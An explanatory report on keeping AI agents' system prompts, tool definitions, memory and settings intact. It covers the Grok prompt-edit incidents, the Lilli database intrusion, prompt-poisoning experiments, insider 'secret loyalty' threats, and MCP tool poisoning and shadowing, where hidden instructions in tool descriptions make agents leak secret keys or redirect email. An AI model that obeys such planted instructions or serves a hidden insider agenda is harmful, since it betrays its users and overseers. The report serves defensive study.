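# Integrity of AI Agents' System Prompts, Tool Definitions, Configuration and Memory

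## What makes up an agent's specification and why changing it changes the agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by calling tools, such as ones that search a mailbox or edit a file. Training fixes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn input text into output text. An agent's purpose and permitted actions depend largely on text and settings that are added after training and that people can change at any time. The developer or operator writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's messages. Tool definitions give each tool's name, its purpose and the format for calling it. Instruction files hold standing guidance, settings switch features on and off, and persistent memory holds text that the agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. Together, these texts and settings make up the agent specification.

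Anyone who can change the specification can change the agent without touching the weights, and often without writing any code. Protecting the specification means knowing which text is in force, who wrote it and whether they were authorized to. Knowing this depends on how the text reaches the model.

### How a host builds one request

Take an office email assistant. A software company (the developer) built it on a model from an AI company, and a small property firm (the operator) runs it for its staff. Its specification is short:

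- a system prompt of four sentences: help the firm's staff with email, write politely, keep tenants' details private, and ask the user before sending anything outside the firm;
- three tools, `search_mail` and `send_mail` from an outside supplier and `read_calendar` from the developer;
- one instruction file, OFFICE.md, with house rules such as copying invoices to the accounts team;
- a settings file that names the model and switches the three tools on;
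- a few memories: Helen signs with her first name, Marlow Heating looks after the boilers, and the landlord of Elm Street prefers a phone call.

Helen, an employee of the firm, asks the assistant to answer Marlow Heating's latest email. The host, the application that runs the model, then assembles a single input.

1. The system prompt goes first. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives every message a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The application sets the role, never the model. OpenAI keeps the system role for itself, so in its format the firm's system prompt travels as a developer message.
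2. The host adds the tool manifest, the full list of tool definitions. In OpenAI's format a system or developer message carries this list, with documentation of what each tool does and the syntax for calling it.
3. OFFICE.md comes next. Coding agents do much the same: OpenAI's Codex begins each session by reading AGENTS.md files, project memories and configuration, as Vaughan (2026) describes. A project can hold dozens of AGENTS.md files, and by convention the one nearest to the file under edit takes precedence.
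4. The host searches the memory store for entries that bear on the request and pastes in what it finds, here the lines on Helen's signature and on Marlow Heating. The Elm Street entry stays in the store and has no effect this time.
5. Helen's message follows.
6. The model responds with a call to `search_mail`. The host has the search run, appends the result as a message with the tool role, and sends the whole sequence to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model marks its turn as finished.

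By the second pass, the input contains words from at least five writers: the developer, the firm, the tool supplier, Helen, and whoever at Marlow Heating wrote the email. The host's software converts all of it into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, with markers for where each message begins and which role it has. The model does not always receive everything. OpenAI notes that a ChatGPT conversation longer than the model's limit loses some of its text, and the user may not know which parts remain. The specification on disk can therefore differ from the one the model received even when nobody has tampered with anything.

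### How tools reach the agent

In older software, a programmer decided which outside service to call and wrote the code that called it. Agents often find their tools while running, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Without a shared protocol, developers connecting M models to N data sources needed up to M × N separate connectors (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025, *Systematization of Knowledge*). With one, each model and data source can implement a single interface.

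MCP has three roles. The host runs the model, a server offers tools, and a client inside the host manages the connection to one server. In the example, the assistant's host has one client for the mail supplier's server and another for the calendar server. The mail server supplies the definitions of `search_mail` and `send_mail`, and the host merges them into the manifest. When the model calls `send_mail`, the host can check the call against policy before the client passes it to the server, which then sends the mail.

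The model chooses among tools by reading their definitions. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems, points out that a tool's description is free text that the protocol does not validate. The input schema declares what kind of data each field takes, but its nested description fields can also hold arbitrary text. According to the paper, MCP also does not require cryptographic proof of a server's identity or content, so trust rests on a web address or a local file path. The property firm's supplier can therefore write text that goes straight into the assistant's input, and the firm may never read it.

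These papers describe a persistent session in which the server registers its tools when the client connects. That description is now out of date, because the Model Context Protocol project's list of proposals marks stateless and sessionless operation as final, along with expiry times for list results. The manifest a host holds is better thought of as a copy that expires, and the server's owner may have edited the original by the time the host fetches it again.

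### The same weights under a different specification

Write W for the weights, S for the specification and x for the rest of the input, meaning the user's message and the tool results. The agent's behaviour y is then

y = f(W, S, x).

Models usually sample their output, so strictly speaking, f gives a probability for each possible y. An agent's effective goals, meaning the goals it actually pursues, depend on both W and S.

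A safety test holds W and one specification, S0, fixed and tries many inputs. Suppose the developer runs the email assistant on 1,000 realistic requests and it never sends a message outside the firm without asking. If the runs are independent, the true rate of such failures is below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, by the rule of three (three divided by the number of runs). This bound applies only to f(W, S0, x), for requests like those in the test. It doesn't apply to S1, a copy of S0 without the sentence about asking first, because none of the runs measured f(W, S1, x).

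The test result for S0 carries over to S1 only if the edit changes f very little for every x that matters. This does not hold in general for a useful model, because people write system prompts to change f. A model that reliably asks when told to ask will stop asking when told not to, if it follows that instruction just as reliably. The better a model follows instructions, the less well the old test predicts its behavior under the new specification. The size of the edit does not show how much f will change, since deleting the word "not" can reverse a rule.

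A test of (W, S0) still gives some evidence about (W, S1), because training is meant to put certain limits into W that hold under any specification, and a developer can test a range of specifications instead of one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two reasons not to rely on this too heavily: training can never cover every context that arises in use, and a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in unfamiliar situations. The same essay places memory and custom instructions outside the model, in the surrounding product. It reports no experiment in which S changed while W stayed fixed. However, one real case is enough to show that changing the specification can change an agent's behavior, and in 2025 an edit to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok changed its public answers.

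S can also change without anyone deliberately editing it. Each time the email assistant stores a memory, it adds an entry to the specification for the next session, and the content of that entry depends on x, which may include a stranger's email. A month after the test, the firm is running a specification that includes these new entries and that nobody has tested with them.

### Which instructions should prevail

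AI companies train their models to rank the people whose words end up in S and x by how much authority their instructions carry. This ranking is called an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, gave the developer's message precedence over the user's when the two conflict. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition*, noted that the document served as guidelines for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people's judgements of outputs shape the model.

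The October 2025 edition has six levels. "Root" rules come only from the Model Spec, and no message can override them. Below these stand OpenAI's system-level rules, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. "Guidelines" are weak defaults that context alone can displace. At the bottom, with no authority at all, are the model's own earlier messages, tool outputs, and quoted or otherwise untrusted text. OpenAI sets out the intended reasoning as a procedure. The model collects every candidate instruction and gives each the authority of the section or message that contains it. It then drops any that conflict with a higher level, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that look like mistakes. An instruction inside Marlow Heating's email counts as information about the email and no more. (OpenAI's "developer" covers both the software company and the property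 firm, a distinction that matters again when one asks who may edit what.)

The six levels of this scheme do not settle how much authority a tool definition has. Tool definitions arrive inside a system or developer message, which suggests that the supplier's words have a developer's authority. But the same document treats JSON, the data format in which hosts commonly write tool schemas, as untrusted by default in any message. A sensible reading would give a definition authority only over how to call its own tool. Shen and colleagues argue that, in practice, models treat text in tool definitions as system-level instructions when choosing a tool.

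Instruction files get their authority by delegation from the user. When a user asks a coding assistant to build a feature, OpenAI expects it to follow the project's AGENTS.md and README files because the user implicitly wants this. Trust depends partly on where the text is found, so an AGENTS.md file in the working directory deserves more trust than a stray text file among the downloads, and a random web page deserves none. The model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask when following them could have serious side effects. These rules apply when the file arrives as a tool output. If the email assistant's host instead pastes OFFICE.md as plain text into the developer message, the text has the same authority as the developer's other instructions, so whoever programmed the host decides whether the file gets that authority.

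OpenAI introduced the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new edition updates the chain of command and adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the editions and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. The new edition now lists manipulation by third parties among the three main sources of risk. Another change is directly relevant to an email assistant. The principle of controlling side effects, which covered sending email in the 2025 text, has moved from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. In Mowshowitz's comparison, Anthropic's constitution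 for its Claude models instead emphasises character and virtue over rules of action.

Models are trained to follow a hierarchy of this kind, but they do so imperfectly. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests them on conflicts between system prompt and user, and between user and tool output, as when a user asks for their latest emails and the tool's output contains a conflicting instruction. It includes controls without any conflict to distinguish failures to rank instructions from failures at the task itself. Agents also often break standing instructions when there is no attacker. In July 2026 Panavas and colleagues published HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark of whether agents keep to a standing document through long tasks. Vaughan reports that the strongest model passed 36.2 percent of tasks under strict grading, and most leading models passed fewer than a quarter. Newer models may do better, but a firm that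 writes "ask before sending" into a file should not assume that the agent will always ask.

### Unchanged, attributable, authorised, harmless

A firm that wants to trust its agent's specification may want to know any of four things. The first is whether the text still matches, byte for byte, what somebody approved, which a digest (a short fingerprint of the data) can check. The second is who wrote it, which a digital signature can help show. The third is whether the author was entitled to write that part of that agent's specification, which depends on the firm's own rules about who decides what. The fourth is whether the content would lead the agent to do damage.

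Whether a text is unchanged, whether its author is known, whether the author was entitled to write it and whether it is harmless are separate questions. If the mail supplier's definition of `send_mail` has contained a harmful instruction since the day the firm approved it, the text is harmful even though it is unchanged and its author is known and entitled to write it. If a trainee corrects a typing error in the system prompt under her own login, the author is known and the text is harmless, but she had no right to make the edit. The firm's manager has every right to delete the sentence about asking first, but might do so to save a few clicks, with bad results.

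Harmlessness is the hardest property to determine because it depends on how the parts combine. Suppose OFFICE.md sensibly tells the assistant to copy invoices to the accounts team, and a memory gives the wrong address for that team. The memory looks like an ordinary fact, but together the two texts cause the assistant to send the firm's invoices to a stranger. Inspecting either text alone would not reveal this. The effect also depends on W, since one model might query the odd address while another uses it.

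OpenAI gives an example of this gap that involves delegation. A user tells the assistant to follow the IT department's new procedures on the company wiki. The department is entitled to issue such procedures, but an attacker has since altered the page to include directions to turn off two-factor authentication. The user granted authority to a location, and the text at that location changed. OpenAI says the model should notice the oddity and ask before acting, which relies on the model's judgement instead of a check that the text is unchanged.

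### Who can write to each part

The parties that the rules allow to change part of an agent's specification are seldom the same as those that can change it. The table shows both for the email assistant. Other deployments will differ, especially where an agent can edit files.

| Part | Developer | Operator | Supplier | User | Outsider | The agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Writes the base text | Adds its own rules | No | No | Only with stolen access | Only if it can edit its own deployment |
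| Tool definitions | Writes those for its own tools | Chooses which servers to connect | Writes and can later change its own | Only if allowed to add servers | By breaking into the supplier | No |
| Instruction file | May ship a template | Writes it | Through supplied code that runs on the same machine | If the folder is shared | Through a file that someone copies in | If it has file access |
| Settings | Sets the defaults | Writes them | Through supplied code, as above | Personal preferences | Only with stolen access | If it has file access |
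| Persistent memory | Designs the store | Can add or delete entries | Through tool results that the agent stores | By asking the agent to remember | Through an email that the agent stores | Writes it routinely |

The supplier's column is the most likely to surprise a manager, because a company that sold the firm a mail connector has ongoing permission to put text in front of the model. More parties can write to memory than to any other component, including outsiders without a password. Anyone can send the firm an email, and a sentence from it becomes part of S if the agent stores it.

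### Is this ordinary software security?

Security engineers may find these risks familiar. Programs have always depended on configuration files, and an attacker who can edit one can make a correct program do the wrong thing. The established defenses are restricting write access, signing releases, reviewing changes and keeping logs. Gaire and colleagues draw a parallel with browser extensions and the package registries npm and PyPI, from which programmers download shared code. These began as open systems, suffered from malicious packages, and then adopted stronger signing and checks on publishers. NVIDIA's AI Red Team showed that a malicious software dependency could overwrite the instruction file read by OpenAI's Codex. According to daily.dev, OpenAI concluded that the risk did not significantly exceed that of a standard compromised dependency. This view has considerable merit, because an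 attacker who already runs code on a machine has many other ways to do harm.

Shen and colleagues describe two incidents, one where the argument holds and one where it fails. In the first, a programming error in mcp-remote, a client package, let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer. A corrected version removes the error. In the second, attackers put malicious files into public GitHub repositories in early 2025. A developer's assistant read one of these files through an MCP tool, and the text redirected it to use a second tool to take data out of private repositories. The attackers had not altered any program, so there was no faulty code to correct.

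Databases once had a comparable weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless program pastes them into its own query. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Role markers show where each message came from, and models are trained to respect them, but instructions and data arrive as tokens in one sequence and pass through the same network. An edit in plain English can therefore redirect the agent, and a scanner that looks for malicious code won't detect it. Such an edit is also harder to review than code, because a programming language defines what each line does, while the effect of a sentence in OFFICE.md depends on the model's weights and everything else in the request.

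The objection is right that established tools work as well on prose as on code for checking whether text is unchanged, who wrote it and whether the author was entitled to write it. It is weakest on whether the content is harmless. Its defenders' best remaining response is to take the important rules out of prose altogether. The firm could have the host block every `send_mail` call to an outside address until Helen approves it. That check would work whatever the specification or the incoming email contained. Gaire and colleagues describe the host as the place for such checks, and report that human approval is the primary and often the only defence against an agent's harmful actions. But the check covers only the actions somebody thought to list, so it would not catch the assistant leaving a tenant's complaint out of a summary. It also relies on Helen reading what she approves, and OpenAI warns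 that constant requests for confirmation can train users to accept them all.

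## Changes to system prompts

The host loads the system prompt from a stored copy each time a conversation starts, so anyone who edits that copy changes what the model reads in every later conversation. Between February and July 2025 this happened three times to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, and each time the results made news.

### Where the text is stored and who can edit it

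The stored copy of a system prompt may be a file in the developer's code repository, a row in a database, or a field that another program fills in with each request. Normally, an engineer proposes a change to a repository file, a colleague reads it, and someone releases a new version. Any person or program with write access to a database can change a row without a release, and nobody can later see the old text unless the database records edits.

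The operator may not see all of the text the model receives. Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API in August 2025 and got the correct answer, although his request contained no date. When he used a system prompt instructing the model to speak French, it gave the date in French. OpenAI therefore appeared to be adding its own prompt to the customer's. The property firm with the email assistant could check every word of its own prompt but would have no way to check text added by the provider.

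An edit to a shared system prompt affects every customer that uses it. Suppose the email assistant's developer serves 400 firms from a single base prompt. If someone deletes the instruction to ask before sending, the change applies to the next conversation at all 400 firms, without any of them installing an update.

Editing a system prompt is also fast. Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a chatbot's output very quickly, with no regard for side effects, would edit its system prompt, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. By contrast, to build a version of Claude obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024, Anthropic's researchers first had to find the parts of the network that represented the bridge and then amplify them. AI companies routinely use the faster method. Drew Breunig, who reviewed a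 17,000-word system prompt for Claude, found many small patches for problems that had come up after release. One stated that Donald Trump was president, which the model could not have learned from training data that ended in October 2024. Such frequent patching makes an unauthorised line harder to spot.

### February 2025: sources critical of Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025. When users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, it put Trump first. xAI's staff responded by adding an instruction not to comment on such cases, as The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported. A day later, X users found another addition, which told Grok to ignore any source that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Both edits put a restriction in plain English into Grok's prompt. xAI stood by one and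 disowned the other, and a reader could not have told from the wording which was which.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the line about sources without asking anyone for confirmation. According to Babuschkin, quoted in eWeek, the employee had seen negative posts on X and "thought it would help". In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) describes the effect as brief but doesn't say when it began. Babuschkin said that xAI reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved.

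VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review. Babuschkin's other posts suggest that the change was reviewed but the reviewers missed the line. The Decoder adds that a larger update went live afterwards, which may explain the oversight.

Babuschkin announced no new safeguard in these posts. He said that the system was working as it should, since users could read the prompt and had caught the problem. (The prompt also told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin explained this as a guard against the text slipping into answers by accident.)

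This incident occurred in 2025, in the days after Grok 3's release, and Nolan and The Decoder covered it as it happened. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* and the AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* both mistakenly place it in 2024.

### May 2025: an edit that bypassed review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of xAI's Grok bot, which answers posts on X. The new text directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the xAI statement that VentureBeat reprinted. Grok then began to tell users about a widely disputed claim of "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions that drew this response, including ones about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match.

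Users and journalists noticed, and CNBC reproduced the replies. They stopped within several hours, and someone deleted many of them, Platformer reports. xAI gave its explanation late the next day. It said that the edit had violated its policies and circumvented its existing review of prompt changes, and it made three promises:

- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change;
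- to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review;
- to set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems miss.

xAI did not say who made the edit, exactly what it changed or how it got past the review. Heise found essentially technical instructions in the prompts that the company then published, and no evidence of political influence. In an exchange with the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci, Grok produced what purported to be the altered text, but Platformer warns that chatbots make such things up.

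The promised checks address the gap that xAI described. Publishing the system prompt helps only if the published version matches the one in use. The monitoring team covers the most problems of the three measures, because it would respond to bad answers whatever their cause, though only after users had seen them.

### July 2025: retired instructions come back

xAI explained the July failure in much more detail. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company traced it to an update of upstream code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update unexpectedly brought back a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones that were no longer supposed to be in use. Grok went on to post praise of Hitler and to call itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without any prompting. xAI's staff noticed bad responses on the morning of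 8 July, but the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot.

To find the cause, xAI's staff ran ablations, experiments in which one removes parts of a system and compares the results. They blamed three instructions in the prompt: to be blunt and unafraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post being answered, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The last two would fit in a company's style guide. xAI concluded that together the three led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech.

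In the notation of the previous section, the retired instructions were part of S and the extremist posts were part of x. Musk also blamed W, writing on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025).

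xAI said that it had removed the deprecated code, restructured the whole system to prevent further abuse and published the new prompt on GitHub. Within days it was editing prompts again. When users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. Willison (2025) picked out the most relevant part of the remedy on GitHub, a new line that told the model to rely on its own independent analysis. xAI described this behaviour as unintended and put it down to the model's knowledge of who had made it, so here a prompt edit was the cure for a problem that no prompt edit had caused.

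### Which of these edits an integrity check would have stopped

An integrity check compares the text in use with the approved text. It would have stopped the May edit if the host had refused to run any prompt without a valid approval and the person responsible could not have produced one. It would probably not have stopped the February edit, because the line went through review and a release system would have treated it as approved, even though the employee had no permission from management.

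The July incident is harder to classify. xAI did not call the update unauthorised in its statement, so it counts as an authorised change that turned out badly, but nobody seems to have intended the old instructions to return. A digest of each stored file might well have matched an approved version, since someone had presumably approved those lines when they were first used. A digest of the complete prompt, computed after the code had assembled it, would have differed from the approved one, and a check for that difference could have blocked the release.

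A digest would not have helped if a manager had knowingly approved the same lines that week. In that case, xAI would have had to test the assembled prompt before release on realistic threads, including some with extremist posts. Its staff ran roughly this kind of test afterwards to find the lines at fault.

### When outsiders can write to the prompt

Grok's prompts were changed from inside the company, but in March 2026 the security firm CodeWall described an assistant whose prompts an outsider could have changed. The consulting firm McKinsey had built the assistant, Lilli, for its more than 43,000 employees. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that CodeWall's autonomous AI agent, starting without a login, gained read and write access to Lilli's entire production database within two hours. The agent got in through SQL injection, described above, in a part of the service that did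 not require a login. The database held 46.5 million chat messages and the system prompts, which set how Lilli answered, how it cited sources and what it refused to do.

CodeWall argues that an attacker could have rewritten those prompts with one database command, without releasing new software, for example to skew financial advice or remove safety instructions. It does not report that anyone did so. Its claim that a modified prompt leaves no log trail is too sweeping, because many databases can record every write if an administrator turns that feature on.

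CodeWall's agent found the flaw on 28 February, and CodeWall told McKinsey the next day. McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) and said it had fixed the flaw within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The statement does not mention the system prompts.

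CodeWall sells security testing and had an interest in a dramatic story. D'Angelo (2026), in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, points out that CodeWall did not publish its exact payloads, which limits what outsiders can confirm. D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI-testing company Promptfoo, considers the incident an ordinary application-security failure that happened to reach an AI system. That seems right about how the intruder got in, and it supports the view that established security practice covers much of this problem. But the consequences depended on how McKinsey stored the prompts. If the application had been able to read them but not write to them, the same break-in would still have exposed many secrets, but the intruder could not have rewritten the assistant's instructions.

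### Experiments with poisoned prompts

*System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) examines what happens once an attacker has such access. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1 on classifying emotions in sentences, spotting spam, finding vulnerabilities in code, answering logic questions and comparing decimal numbers. They asked some questions on their own and others after earlier rounds of conversation, and they put the instructions either in the dedicated system field or inside the user's message.

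The crudest attack states a false rule. It was highly effective in every setting, and models failed to report code flaws that they had previously identified. According to the researchers, models follow such an instruction because it is clear, easy to carry out and breaks no rule. The attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, a trick to get past a model's safety training.

A subtler attack plants worked examples with wrong answers. It mainly affected questions that resembled the examples, and it had more effect in longer conversations. Another attack plants examples that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. It should worry reviewers, because anyone who checks only the answers would approve the examples. This second attack worked well on GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, moderately on the large reasoning models and poorly on the smaller DeepSeek-R1. The researchers think the large reasoning models detected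 the inconsistency and hesitated, while the smaller one could not follow the faulty logic. The comparison is somewhat shaky because they count GPT-4o as a reasoning model, although it was not trained to reason at length before answering.

Users could do little to protect themselves. In tests of the faulty-reasoning attack on DeepSeek-V3, asking the model to think step by step did not help. On the decimal task, only a user prompt that spelled out the correct procedure in detail prevented the error, so this defense requires users to already know how to do the task.

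The study grades each attack as highly, partly or not effective but gives no attack success rates, so "highly effective" could mean 70 percent of answers or all of them. The models it tested are also old, and current ones are probably better at spotting bad arithmetic. But developers still train models to follow clear instructions in the system prompt, so the result for plainly stated false rules will probably apply to current models better than the other results do.

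### Insiders

The people who maintain a prompt are best placed to tamper with it. *AI Integrity*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. Including secret modifications is important because an executive may have full authority to edit a prompt and still hide the edit from everyone it affects.

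*Secretly Loyal AIs*, a 2025 essay that draws heavily on a report about AI-enabled coups by the research group Forethought, considers how an insider might make an AI system covertly serve one person's interests. An insider who used a plain-text instruction would have to overwrite the system prompt used across the company's systems and ensure that only allies could read it, which the essay considers implausible. It rates a disguised instruction as much more plausible, but the insider would then have to retrain the model to understand the disguise and get that model deployed, which takes far more than access to a text file. As a defence, the essay proposes that at least the alignment team and the red team (staff who attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses) should be able to read the prompt and its history of changes.

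The Grok incidents partly support this argument. The February line was in plain text, and people who could read the prompt soon found it. But the known cases are only those that somebody noticed, and the May edit was very clumsy. An instruction that biased answers only when a user asked about South Africa might have gone unnoticed for months. The argument also assumes that many colleagues can read the prompt, which is true only if the company allows it.

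Signatures protect less well against insiders than against an outsider who breaks into the database, because insiders hold the signing keys. An engineer with a key can sign a harmful prompt, and a chief executive can tell the engineer to do it. Signing still narrows the list of suspects and leaves evidence. Requiring two people to approve each change would force a dishonest insider to find an accomplice or a careless reviewer, but reviewers do miss things, as xAI's did when they missed the line in February. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) recommends "zero-trust" rules for access to the training pipeline, under which nobody is trusted by default, including executives. A company could apply the same rules to its prompts.

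If a company's leaders agree on a hidden change, its internal controls will not stop it, and people outside the company have to detect it. Grok had previously named Musk and Trump when asked who spread the most misinformation on X. When The Decoder asked again in April 2025, Grok replied that the question was hard to settle. It gave the new answer across two versions of the model and several rephrasings, which suggested a deliberate change. The answers alone could not show whether someone had edited the prompt or retrained the model, or who had approved the change.

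## Instructions hidden in tool definitions

Tool poisoning means placing instructions for the model in a tool definition, usually to make the agent leak data or misuse another tool. Changing the system prompt of Grok or Lilli required an employee's access or a flaw in the surrounding software. A tool supplier can reach the model without either, because the host passes the supplier's tool definitions to it.

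### From the server's reply to the model

When the email assistant's client fetches the mail supplier's tool list, the host adds the tool definitions to the model's input. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that MCP does not limit the length of a description. Li and Gao (2025) found in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* that the hosts they tested accepted this text without checking it.

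The model draws on the descriptions when it decides which tool to call, and on the notes in the input schema when it fills in the fields. It doesn't have to call a tool to be affected by that tool's definition. Write d₁ to dₙ for the definitions in the manifest and r for the rest of the input. The probability that the model writes a particular call c is then

P(c | d₁, …, dₙ, r).

The model's output is conditioned on every tool definition in the request, including those of tools unrelated to the task. If the firm adds a third server that offers a currency converter, the converter's definition appears alongside that of `send_mail` in every request, even for staff who never convert currency. If the converter's definition contains a sentence about how to send email, that sentence is in the model's input when Helen asks for a reply to Marlow Heating.

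Researchers call this tool shadowing, and it leaves few traces. The converter's server receives no call, and Helen's activity log lists only `send_mail`. A rule limiting what the converter may do would not stop the attack, because the trusted mail tool performs the harmful action.

Hosts can also mishandle tool calls. Li and Gao connected Cursor, a popular coding agent, to two servers whose tools had the same name, and Cursor always ran the tool listed first, whichever one the model had chosen. After a server was removed, models sometimes picked a tool that remained only in the conversation history, and none of the four hosts checked that the tool still existed before trying to call it.

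### Two demonstrations on Cursor

The term "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025. Invariant Labs, which develops security software for agents, tried the attack on Cursor in two ways.

In one demonstration, the malicious tool was presented as a way to add two numbers but had an extra text field. Its description led the agent to read private files on the user's computer, including one that held a login key, and to put their contents in the extra field. When the agent called the tool, the contents went to the server's owner. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window showed a simplified summary, and even its expanded view left out part of the data.

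The other demonstration used shadowing. Cursor was connected to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with an arithmetic tool. The arithmetic tool's description changed how the agent used the email tool, and the agent sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The only evidence in the log was in the email call's arguments.

Invariant Labs recommended showing users full tool descriptions, pinning tool versions and putting stricter boundaries between servers. It also warned of rug pulls, in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it.

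In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, Willison (2025) replied that the weakness arises whenever a model has tools and reads text from strangers, and is not inherent to MCP. An incoming WhatsApp message could do the same harm without a malicious server. That is correct, but a tool definition is more useful to an attacker than a message, because it is present in every request while the server is connected and often arrives in a part of the input that the model treats as the developer's. Willison also advised developers to read "should" as "must" in the MCP specification's guidance that a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call.

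### MCPTox: the first large test

Four months later, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, measured how often such attacks work. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 genuine tools and had language models draft 1,348 test cases, which they checked by hand. In each case the model received a server's genuine tools, one poisoned tool and a harmless request. The poisoned tool never ran, and the attack succeeded if the model wrote a call to a genuine tool that carried out the hidden instruction.

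On average across 20 model settings, attacks achieved their aim in 36.5 percent of valid runs. The rate was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8 percent. Attacks that altered one detail of a tool call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded more often than attacks that added a separate call.

Models rarely refused, and the highest refusal rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, was below 3 percent. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction. In almost a fifth of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which Wang and colleagues did not count as a success because the attack was meant to stay hidden.

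These figures are mainly of historical interest, because developers have since replaced most of the models. MCPTox also recorded the models' tool calls without running them, so it could not show whether any data would have left the machine.

### 9,720 runs with working tools

In November 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, presented a test that did run the calls. They combined 18 models from nine providers with 12 setups: eleven agent frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and OpenAI's API without a framework. They tested each combination on 45 attack scenarios, 26 of which put the instruction in a tool's description.

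In every run, the agent connected to a legitimate server, which offered five tools for handling files and making web requests, and a malicious server, which supplied the poisoned text. A shared folder contained a made-up secret. The user asked for something harmless, and a separate web server, the "canary", recorded anything that arrived at the attacker's address.

Of the 9,720 runs, 505 produced an error or could not take place. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the remaining 9,215, or 22.9 percent. Shaikh and Montaruli sorted the successes by the strength of the evidence:

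- In 1,371 runs (64.9 percent of successes), the agent sent off a call that served the attack, but nothing reached the canary.
- In 487 runs (23.0 percent), a web request reached the canary without the secret.
- In 255 runs (12.1 percent), the secret itself arrived.

Confirmed theft of the secret therefore occurred in only 2.8 percent of scored runs, but a real attacker could have obtained more. In 1,067 of the runs with the weakest evidence, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and returned a dummy reply instead of forwarding anything. A real attacker would control that server and could read whatever the call contained.

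The results look stable. Two complete runs gave the same verdict in 93.5 percent of cases, and their overall success rates differed by 0.1 percentage points. The researchers also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

### Why nine setups gave the same result

Eight frameworks appeared to offer little protection beyond the bare API. Across these nine of the 12 setups, pooled success rates were between 23.4 and 26.1 percent. A chi-squared test, which compares such differences with what chance would produce, showed no significant difference among the nine (p = 0.91). The test assumes independent runs, which these were not, and the researchers offer a similar statistic for the wider set only as a description. Their reading of the code is consistent with the result, since they found that no framework inspected tool descriptions before passing them on.

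The three exceptions were accidents of design:

- Pydantic AI (16.6 percent) rejects two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the malicious server had copied a genuine tool's name, so many of those attacks ended before the model saw them.
- AG2 (4.6 percent) rarely completed the outgoing call. The model still wrote it, so another way of running tools might have let it through.
- smolagents (34.4 percent) presents tools to the model as Python code, which seems to have made the attacks more effective.

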